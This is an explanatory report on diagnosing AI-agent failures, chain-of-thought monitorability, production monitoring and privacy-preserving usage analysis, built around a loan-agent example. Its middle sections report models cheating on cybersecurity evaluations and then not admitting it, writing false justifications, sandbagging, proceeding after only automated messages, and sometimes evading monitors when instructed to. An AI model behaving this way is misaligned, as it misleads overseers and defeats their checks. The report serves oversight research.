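*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failures on questions that mostly require research on the web or in files. For each failure, three experts identified the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success, and the agent responsible for that step. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

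Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. It named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Picking a step at random would have succeeded in about 11.6% of cases, averaged in the same way. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step.

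Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It concludes that a model often picks the right agent for the wrong reason. In the loan case, knowing that the agent was at fault rather than the scoring tool would narrow the search, but the lender would still have to find which of the agent's actions to fix.

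Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They also had it convert each log into a graph before looking for the mistake. The graph links two steps if the later one reused something from the earlier one that contributed to the failure. The model then works backwards from the failure and checks each link against the original log. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found the right step when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

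| Method | Logs of up to 10 steps | Logs of up to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, best of three methods | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5, whole log at once | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Opus 5, with graph | 55.2% | 29.3% |

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest scores on the full benchmark, identifying the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. Its method also traces how later steps used earlier ones. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of films, and a second agent compared two rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The method identified the comparison as the error, as the human experts had. In the loan case, too, one entry contains the right data and the next uses it wrongly.

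Both groups were testing their own methods. Independent figures for Opus 5 also vary. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the model, given a simple prompt, identified the right step in 35.7% of the longer cases. This is higher than Bakish and colleagues achieved with their graph, but it represents ten of 28 logs, so two or three different answers would have changed the percentage considerably.

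Results also depend on which collection of failures researchers use. On Who&When Pro, where researchers deliberately inserted the errors, Deng and colleagues found the right step in up to 80.3% of cases, and even a simple prompt reached about 70%. A method in *ReCast* (2026) ranked the right step first in 84% of cases in one collection but in 36% and 27% in two parts of another. A lender can't infer from these scores how often a model would find the mistake in the lender's own logs.

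A model may also have useful information that doesn't reach its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the faulty step in a log from a model's internal activity as the model read the log. With a small model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter cases, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it was trained on logs with the faulty step marked and could have learned where in a log mistakes usually occur.

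### The effect of missing fields

The Who&When logs used in these tests include what each agent produced but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that, in at least 21% of the dataset's cases, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from such logs.

They therefore built a collection of 220 failures with full traces, and measured how well a model found the right agent and step after they removed some of the fields. By default, the model had the correct answer to the task and could search the trace and retrieve fields as needed.

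| Available record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

This is direct evidence that the content of a log matters, because the failures and the method were the same in each row and only the record changed. Removing the inputs reduced success at finding the step more than removing the system information did. In the loan log, removing the inputs would remove entry 3, which contains the right income. An investigator would see that the agent sent €1,900 to the scoring tool but would have no reason to think the figure was wrong.

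Even with the full trace, the models failed to identify 70% of the decisive steps. Some of these steps may be hard for anyone to identify, since the experts who labelled the collection initially disagreed about many of them. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might make better use of a full trace.

A log's arrangement can matter as well as its contents. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding or removing any evidence. With Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, grouping raised the share of correctly identified steps in the shorter logs from 20.6% to 48.4%. With Opus 5, the share rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%. Grouping seems to help weaker models most.

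The right answer also depends on how researchers define the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In the loan case, that is entry 4, where the agent sent the wrong income. Chen and colleagues consider whether a later participant was responsible for catching the mistake. If the officer's job includes checking the figures, the decisive step is entry 7, her approval. The lender might need both answers to repair the agent and improve the review.

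### Failures with no decisive step

Some failures can't be traced to a single step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They judged whether a run had succeeded by the final state of the company's database. To find the decisive step, they looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result.

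They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped before completing the task or handed it to a person, often with a polite message and no error. The lender's agent would fail this way if it told an applicant that a colleague would be in touch but never passed on the application. Every entry in the log might look normal, because the mistake was something the agent didn't do.

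Researchers often label the last step as the decisive one in these cases. In tests by Naagarajan and Streif, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time. A model can score well in the same way without diagnosing anything. They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule of this kind. By that measure, the methods they tested showed no advantage on failures where the agent gave up, but several published methods kept a clear advantage on other benchmarks.

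A model reading the transcript couldn't reliably tell that these runs had failed either. One language model labelled 99% of all runs as failures, and its confidence separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. This gives the lender a reason to log the state of the application when a run ends, as well as what the agent wrote about it.

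Naagarajan and Streif had more success comparing the agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. Given a randomly chosen failed run and successful run, this measure ranks the failed one as more unusual about 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a measure based on the transcript's text. The advantage was smaller for failures with no tool errors, where the internal measure reached 62%. Operators can use this measure only if they can record the model's internal activity, which a lender using a model through another company's service usually can't.

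### Identifying authors without a log

Text often gets separated from its log. An officer may paste an agent's draft into an email, or the lender may delete the trace and keep only the letter. Nian and colleagues describe a method for identifying afterwards which of several agents wrote each part of a text.

This method requires each agent to slightly change the probabilities of its tokens as it writes, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with access to the registry of keys can later test each section of the text for each agent's pattern. Where the best match changes from one agent to another, she infers that a different agent took over.

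In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It also reconstructed the order of the agents' passages with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95. In a harder test, the researchers removed all agent identifiers, and the method scored 22% to 24% on attribution, compared with 0% to 4% for rival methods. This score is for identifying agents, not tokens, so the gap between it and the 82% to 87% doesn't measure how much accuracy the method lost without the identifiers.

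The lower figure isn't impressive in itself, because random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. However, the rival methods' scores suggest that the test was stricter than a simple choice of agent. Here too, the researchers were testing their own method, and they tested it against accidental damage but not against deliberate attempts to erase the patterns.

Even with perfect results, the investigator could answer only one of her questions. She might learn that the loan agent wrote the sentence about the applicant's debts and that another agent wrote the rest of the letter. She couldn't recover the income sent to the scoring tool, because it was in a tool call, not in the letter. She also couldn't tell whether an officer had approved the draft.

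### Running the same case again

The lender could run the case again if the log has gaps, or to find out what the agent would have done with the correct income. This is harder than it sounds, even with the same model and prompt.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. An operator can turn this off by setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different texts. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines reported generating 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts.

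The cause was that a server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The software may add up the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Because computers round their results, the order can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this kind of difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

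Thinking Machines then changed the calculations so that their results no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The company was testing its own solution, and on a single prompt, but the result shows that exact replay is possible in principle. Recording the random draws, as Mahale recommends for causal analysis, is therefore not enough for exact replay if the server's calculations vary with its workload. Mahale treats independence from batch size as the factor that limits how exactly a run can be repeated. A lender that uses a model through another company's service can't change these calculations itself.

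Mahale's other requirements for replay also apply here. The lender needs the stored file from entry 3, and it must keep the replay from sending a second letter or paying out a loan. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, a replay would test its successor instead.

So far, replay has improved diagnosis only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun a system from a suspected step and test what would have happened otherwise, it found the right step in 33.3% of cases, up from 30.3% with the full trace alone. When the model didn't know the correct answer to the task, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. Including the agents' inputs and the information about the system made a much larger difference in the same collection, so a lender with a limited budget should probably complete its log before it builds a replay system.

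## Tests of written reasoning as a record of decisions

The loan agent's log shows that the credit file gave a monthly income of €2,900 and that the agent sent €1,900 to the scoring tool, but it does not show why the figures differ. The agent may have miscopied a digit, or it may have left out a €1,000 bonus as too irregular to count. The lender could prevent a copying error with an automatic check, but it would need a rule about bonuses to address the second case. If the lender stored the agent's chain of thought, an investigator might find a sentence about the bonus there.

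Someone who reads a model's written reasoning to find out why it produced a figure might find no reason, or one that had no influence on the figure. The model generates its reasoning text the same way it generates its other output, and nothing forces the text to match the calculation that produced the figure.

### What the text adds and what it leaves out

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only automated messages. In some of these cases, the model identified the messages as automated in its reasoning text. A log of actions would show a request, a reply and then the action, a sequence that looks much like approval.

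Reasoning text can also show that a test result may not carry over to ordinary use. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian article, the models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of OpenAI's coding agent.

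The same article describes an experiment from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers then rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. A false justification is worse for an investigator than no explanation, because it leads her to the wrong cause.

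These percentages may understate what a careful reader could learn. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Newer models also leave things out of their written reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and some wrote hardly any reasoning for that step. When asked afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

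### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical reason to expect a model's written reasoning to contain something useful. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can return to a lower one only if the model writes a token, which it then reads in at the bottom of the stack. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text, much as a person multiplying two long numbers needs paper.

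Korbak and colleagues argue that people can usually read a model's written reasoning because models learn from human writing and tend to keep the ordinary meanings of words, but they don't claim that this always holds. Even readable reasoning may leave out the part an investigator needs, since a model could write out harmless calculations and handle the decisive consideration internally.

The argument also applies only to hard tasks. A model can copy an income figure without writing out any reasoning, so for that step the lender depends on the model's tendency to reason in writing when it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead, to need extended reasoning, but they leave open whether the most severe harms generally do.

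"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that developers' training choices could weaken both a model's need to reason in writing and its tendency to do so. Much of the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If developers greatly scale up training that rewards only correct answers, the written reasoning may drift away from readable language. If they reward qualities of the reasoning itself, such as being short or inoffensive, it may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Even rewards for pleasant final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A new architecture could also let models carry out long calculations without writing them down.

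### Measuring how much the text reveals

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests that other developers have since adopted. One model performs a task. A second model, the monitor, reads some or all of the record and answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers already know the right answer, or can establish it independently. There are three kinds of test:

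| Test | Question for the monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Did a change to the input influence the answer? | The researchers add a hint to a question |
| Process | Which steps did the model take? | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome-property | Does the output have a particular property? | A coding task where the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring |

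The main metric, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag runs that lack it. The score is the product of the two rates. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which a hint changed the answer, and 10 of 100 in which it didn't. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags no runs scores 0 × 1 = 0. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

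A score of 0.72 is less reassuring when the problem is rare. If a hidden influence affected 50 of the lender's 10,000 decisions, the same monitor would correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 995 others, so only about one flag in 26 would be correct.

Chance complicates the intervention tests, because a model may change its answer even without a hint. When the developers of the language model Beam reused the tests, they sampled 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the responses used to select prompts where the intervention seemed to work can't also be used for scoring, because the selection favours effects that chance has exaggerated.

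A hint may also be present without affecting the model's answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score that allows for this. If a model solves 40% of attempts without a hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least half of the successes in the attempts with the hint. A monitor that attributes half of those successes to the hint scores 0.5/0.5 = 1, and one that attributes 30% of them to it scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

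Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, so developers can sometimes choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier. The smaller model needs more computing for the same result, and Инк, a Russian business magazine, points out that this matters to companies that process millions of requests. Shorter reasoning isn't always harder to monitor, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts many tokens at once and then refines them, was about as monitorable as a comparable ordinary model, even though its reasoning was shorter in every test.

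Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale they studied. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracked g-mean² during the training of two models, argues that reinforcement learning can improve monitorability as a side effect. Later results from OpenAI make this seem less certain.

### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

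In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning generally did much better than monitors given only actions and final outputs. The size of the advantage depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Highly destructive behaviour is usually clear from the actions alone, as an unapproved payment would be from the loan log. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is OpenAI's example of behaviour that a monitor can hardly tell from honest failure without the reasoning. The income figure of €1,900 raises the same difficulty.

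Showing a monitor the reasoning can also make it miss more violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra read records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. AISI points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. The reasoning may also have offered a plausible excuse for each action, which the monitor accepted. One comparison of unknown size doesn't overturn the general pattern, but an investigator would be wise to assess the actions before reading the agent's account of them.

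### The decline since September 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) describes a test in which models had to solve problems while following an instruction about their reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase. Models that can't do this are presumably also poor at disguising their reasoning. Across 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

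Astra did far better at this six months later. It followed the instruction in 60.9% of reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability has decreased and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

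OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Both points are relevant to how dangerous the model is. But the system card also reports lower scores on Guan and colleagues' tests, which are closer to the lender's situation because nobody asked the model to hide anything.

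Most of that decline came from shorter reasoning, including more texts that were empty or nearly empty. Where Astra wrote as much as its predecessor, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those tests, the researchers' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like a reason independent of that change, so an investigator who read one such text would have no cause to doubt it.

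Astra's actions and final outputs, however, revealed more than its predecessor's. Part of this difference was real, because in certain tests Astra's final answers cited the added information more often, and part came from the monitor's mistakes about the older model. When the monitor had both the reasoning and the actions, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than the older model.

AISI measured how much models can do without written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This weakens the argument of Korbak and colleagues, since fewer tasks now require written reasoning. The study itself, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that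 many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without text to better initial training and to some changes in architecture. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Astra's control grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this in earlier models, so the reassuring result from 2025 may not hold for current ones.

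Both abilities are only indirect signs of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability in 12 models depended on the kind of control and the test used. OpenAI nevertheless expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

The role of Astra's architecture is disputed. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, so the model can take more steps before it has to write anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its text. Several safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead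 work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### Whether to train on the reasoning

Developers disagree about whether they should ever reward or penalise the reasoning text itself, a practice called process supervision. It could correct bad reasoning directly, and it would help with tasks whose results are hard to check. But the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it acts.

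The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. It also says that process supervision may turn out to be the right approach even if it somewhat reduces monitorability. Korbak and colleagues take a similar view and add that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning text in its current form could rule out better safety measures. OpenAI is stricter in practice and keeps its automated graders from seeing the reasoning.

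The decline in Astra's monitorability complicates OpenAI's position, because the company is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. Avoiding such grading is therefore not enough to preserve monitorability, though grading could still have reduced it further.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a model for written reasoning that is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which here means how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three. However, they were testing their own method on models prepared for the experiment. Reasoning can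 also predict an output without explaining it. If an agent always writes "her debts are too high" before it refuses an application, the refusal is easy to predict, even if the real cause was a news article about the applicant's employer.

### How an investigator can use the text

Reasoning text is most useful when it contains a specific claim that can be checked against other records. If the loan agent wrote that it was excluding a €1,000 bonus, the investigator can look for the bonus in the credit file. She can then rerun the case several times without the bonus and see whether the agent still sends €1,900. If the bonus is in the file and the figure changes in the replays, she has good evidence of the cause. If the file lists no bonus, the agent may have invented it, which is a different fault.

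An omission from the written reasoning is much weaker evidence than a statement in it. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmless-looking text isn't strong evidence of safety when a model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning. If the reasoning for a refusal doesn't mention the applicant's ethnicity, ethnicity may still have played a part, and the lender would have to test that by comparing applicants. The text also can't replace the log's records of the agent's inputs or the officer's approval, because a sentence such as "the officer has approved this" shows only that the model wrote it.

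The value of written reasoning as a record also depends on the model. A lender that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra would have kept the same kind of record but would probably have learned less from it. The lender would need new monitorability results for each version it uses, and someone must be able to read the full text. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor the Frontier Model Forum goes as far as recommending that developers publish the text, since public scrutiny could push developers to make it presentable. OpenAI restricted even AISI's access for a time by asking it to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

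## Monitoring of systems in use, and the limits set by privacy

Before launch, the lender can test its agent on a thousand old applications. Once in use, the agent will have to process documents that the testers never saw, and applicants may write differently because they know software will read their applications. Rao and colleagues point out that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which can't reproduce the variety of real use or the effects of combining an AI system with other software and people's routines.

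Some problems don't show up in any single case. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic noticed many accounts asking its assistant, Claude, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so staff could identify the abuse only by analysing the accounts together. Anthropic then removed the accounts. No test before release could have found this network, because it didn't exist yet.

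Developers also can't learn from a test what people will use a system for. In 2026, Stanford researchers studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude. In over half of them, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks and keep consequential ones for themselves. Claude itself judged which tasks were consequential, so the exact share is uncertain, but a developer who had tested mainly low-stakes tasks would still have reason to test consequential ones.

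### Detecting drift

To detect drift, the lender first compares recent applications with a reference set, such as the applications it received while testing the agent. Once borrowers have repaid or defaulted, it checks whether the scores were right.

For the first comparison, lenders often use the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands and calculate each band's share of the reference set, *r*, and of recent applications, *s*. The index is

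PSI = Σ (*s* − *r*) × ln(*s*/*r*).

A band contributes nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if the share has moved either way. Suppose the lender's applicants have become poorer:

| Monthly income | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €2,000 | 30% | 50% | 0.102 |
| €2,000 to €4,000 | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Over €4,000 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |

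The total is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 means a major shift. This total falls between them, so it is worth a closer look.

Drift in the inputs doesn't necessarily make a lender's scoring tool less accurate. Suppose the tool expects 8% of borrowers in the lowest band to default, 4% in the middle band and 2% in the highest. Even if the lender approves the same proportion of each band as before, a shift towards lower-band applicants can raise the expected default rate from 4.8% to 5.7%. If 5.7% do default, and each band matches its forecast, the tool is as accurate as it was before the shift.

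Conversely, interest rates might rise while the same kinds of people keep applying. The index would stay at zero, but if the default rate doubled in every band, the true overall rate would be 9.6% while the tool still predicted 4.8%. Only the check against outcomes would reveal the error.

Repayment outcomes may take a year or more to arrive, and they never arrive for people the lender refused. If the agent wrongly turns away self-employed applicants, the repayment records of everyone it approved won't show the error. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses.

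A lender can detect some faults sooner if its log has the right fields. Suppose a new version of the language model starts leaving bonuses out of income. The average income in the credit files would stay the same, while the average that the agent sends to the scoring tool would fall. Only if the lender records both figures could it notice this within days, without waiting for anyone to default.

A lender that always uses last month's data as the reference set can miss a slow change, because each month's difference looks small. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners often don't know exactly what to monitor or how, and that they struggle to keep up with frequent releases from their suppliers.

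### One failure in 50,000

Rare failures are harder to monitor because even a large sample may contain none. Suppose a chatbot handles 2 million conversations a day and fails seriously in one of every 50,000, or 40 a day. If the operator examines a random 1% of conversations, it will review 20,000 a day and find 0.4 failures on average. On about two days in three, the sample will contain no failures.

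The operator will probably use software to examine the conversations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In the 1% sample, it would raise about 200 false alarms and 0.36 true ones a day. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 17 hours a day to find one failure every three days.

Examining every conversation finds more failures, but the proportion of false alarms stays the same. A second check on the flagged conversations lowers that proportion. The last row of the table assumes that the second detector is as good as the first and that their mistakes are unrelated.

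| Method | Failures found per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, 1% sample | 0.36 | 200 |
| One detector, all conversations | 36 | 20,000 |
| Two detectors in sequence, all conversations | 32 | 200 |

With two detectors, about one alarm in seven is real. In practice the share would be lower, because a harmless conversation that triggers one detector is likely to trigger the other. For example, both could flag a security researcher discussing an attack.

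The second detector examines only about 1% of the traffic, so it can be slower and use more computation. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic used this design to reduce the extra computation for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen also warn that people still have to review the alarms. Analysts in cybersecurity monitoring centres receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important signals, and 71% of them report burnout.

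Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor high-stakes uses more closely than others, and not to log every reasoning step and tool call. They point to network engineers, who often record only one data packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring how common something is. If 5% of a chatbot's replies contain a mistake, a sample of 20,000 replies will usually give an estimate within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate.

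Logging only a sample of runs is of little use to someone with a complaint. Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a use that needs closer monitoring is an agent that checks loan applications for compliance. If a lender logged 1% of that agent's runs, it would have no record for about 99 of every 100 applicants who disputed a refusal. The lender could reasonably log every run and review only a sample.

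### Crashes that Tesla's data missed

Automatic reporting from cars to their maker may not solve the problem of sampling, even though every car is under observation. In April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ended an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla had already filed a recall of every model with Autopilot because it had concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

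Investigators assessing Tesla's Autopilot reviewed 956 crashes. They couldn't use about half of them, because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't involved (The Washington Times, 2024). In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

The regulator also found that Tesla didn't know about many crashes. Its cars generally sent a crash record only if the airbags deployed, which happens in just 18% of the crashes that police record. If Teslas are typical, most such crashes would produce no record. A company that knows how far its cars have driven but misses many of their crashes will calculate a crash rate per mile that is too low.

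Most of the missing crashes were probably minor, since the airbags did not deploy. But data can also be missing for the worst crashes. According to a 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla receives no data if a crash destroys the equipment that sends it, and this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

Other carmakers had even less data. In 2022, Tesla accounted for nearly 70% of the 392 driver-assistance crashes that a dozen companies had reported to NHTSA. Michigan Public (2022) explains that Tesla's figure may have been high partly because its cars reported crashes as they happened, while other companies lacked this equipment and might never hear of a crash. Regulators who ranked the companies by these counts could have penalised the one with the most complete crash data.

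Tesla has also filed reports late. NHTSA generally required companies to report these crashes within one or five days of learning of them, but according to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla submitted some several months afterwards. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In October 2025, NHTSA sent the company a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), as part of an audit of whether it had complied.

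The lender's log could have a similar gap if the agent's software wrote an entry only when a run finished. Runs that failed halfway would be missing, and the failure rate would look lower than it was. If the software also wrote an entry when each run started, the lender could count the runs that never finished.

### Summaries instead of conversations

To monitor what people discuss with a chatbot, someone or something has to read what they wrote. Anthropic built Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights, so that its analysts could study how people use Claude without reading the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

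1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
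5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

Analysts see the titles, the summaries and figures such as the size of each cluster. A cluster might show that many people ask for help disputing a refused loan, but not who they are or which lender refused them.

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on harmful topics, which they attribute partly to overlapping categories and lower-quality test data. When they checked clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations didn't clearly belong where Clio had put them.

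They also tested how well Clio protects privacy, using 5,000 real conversations. An automated checker found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024. At that price, an operator could process 2 million a day for under $1,000.

But Clio hides rare events by design. A failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would affect about five of the 250,000 in the Stanford study. Clio would discard a cluster that small or merge it into a larger one with a more general title. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

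It can also make common problems look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where there is none worth mentioning. Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may end up in a cluster about "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore advises against using such clusters to estimate how common a harm is. The published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics, so the 94% cannot be used to judge how reliable the finding on consequential tasks is.

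These mistakes are hard to catch because researchers can't compare a cluster with the conversations in it. The Stanford team and two other outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results with Claude's users, who tend to bring different tasks. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of an Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had distorted them.

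When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops some of the privacy protections. It keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few staff may see the results. This is hard to avoid, since Anthropic can't close an abusive account without knowing which account it is. Because of these changes, the privacy results from the research version don't carry over to the safety version.

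Even the research version may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio running on Claude models. They identified the disease in 39% of invented medical chats, compared with 22% when they guessed from what they already knew about the patient. With 100,000 chats in the system and more known about each patient, they could extract the disease from only 2% of the invented chats, but those answers were all correct.

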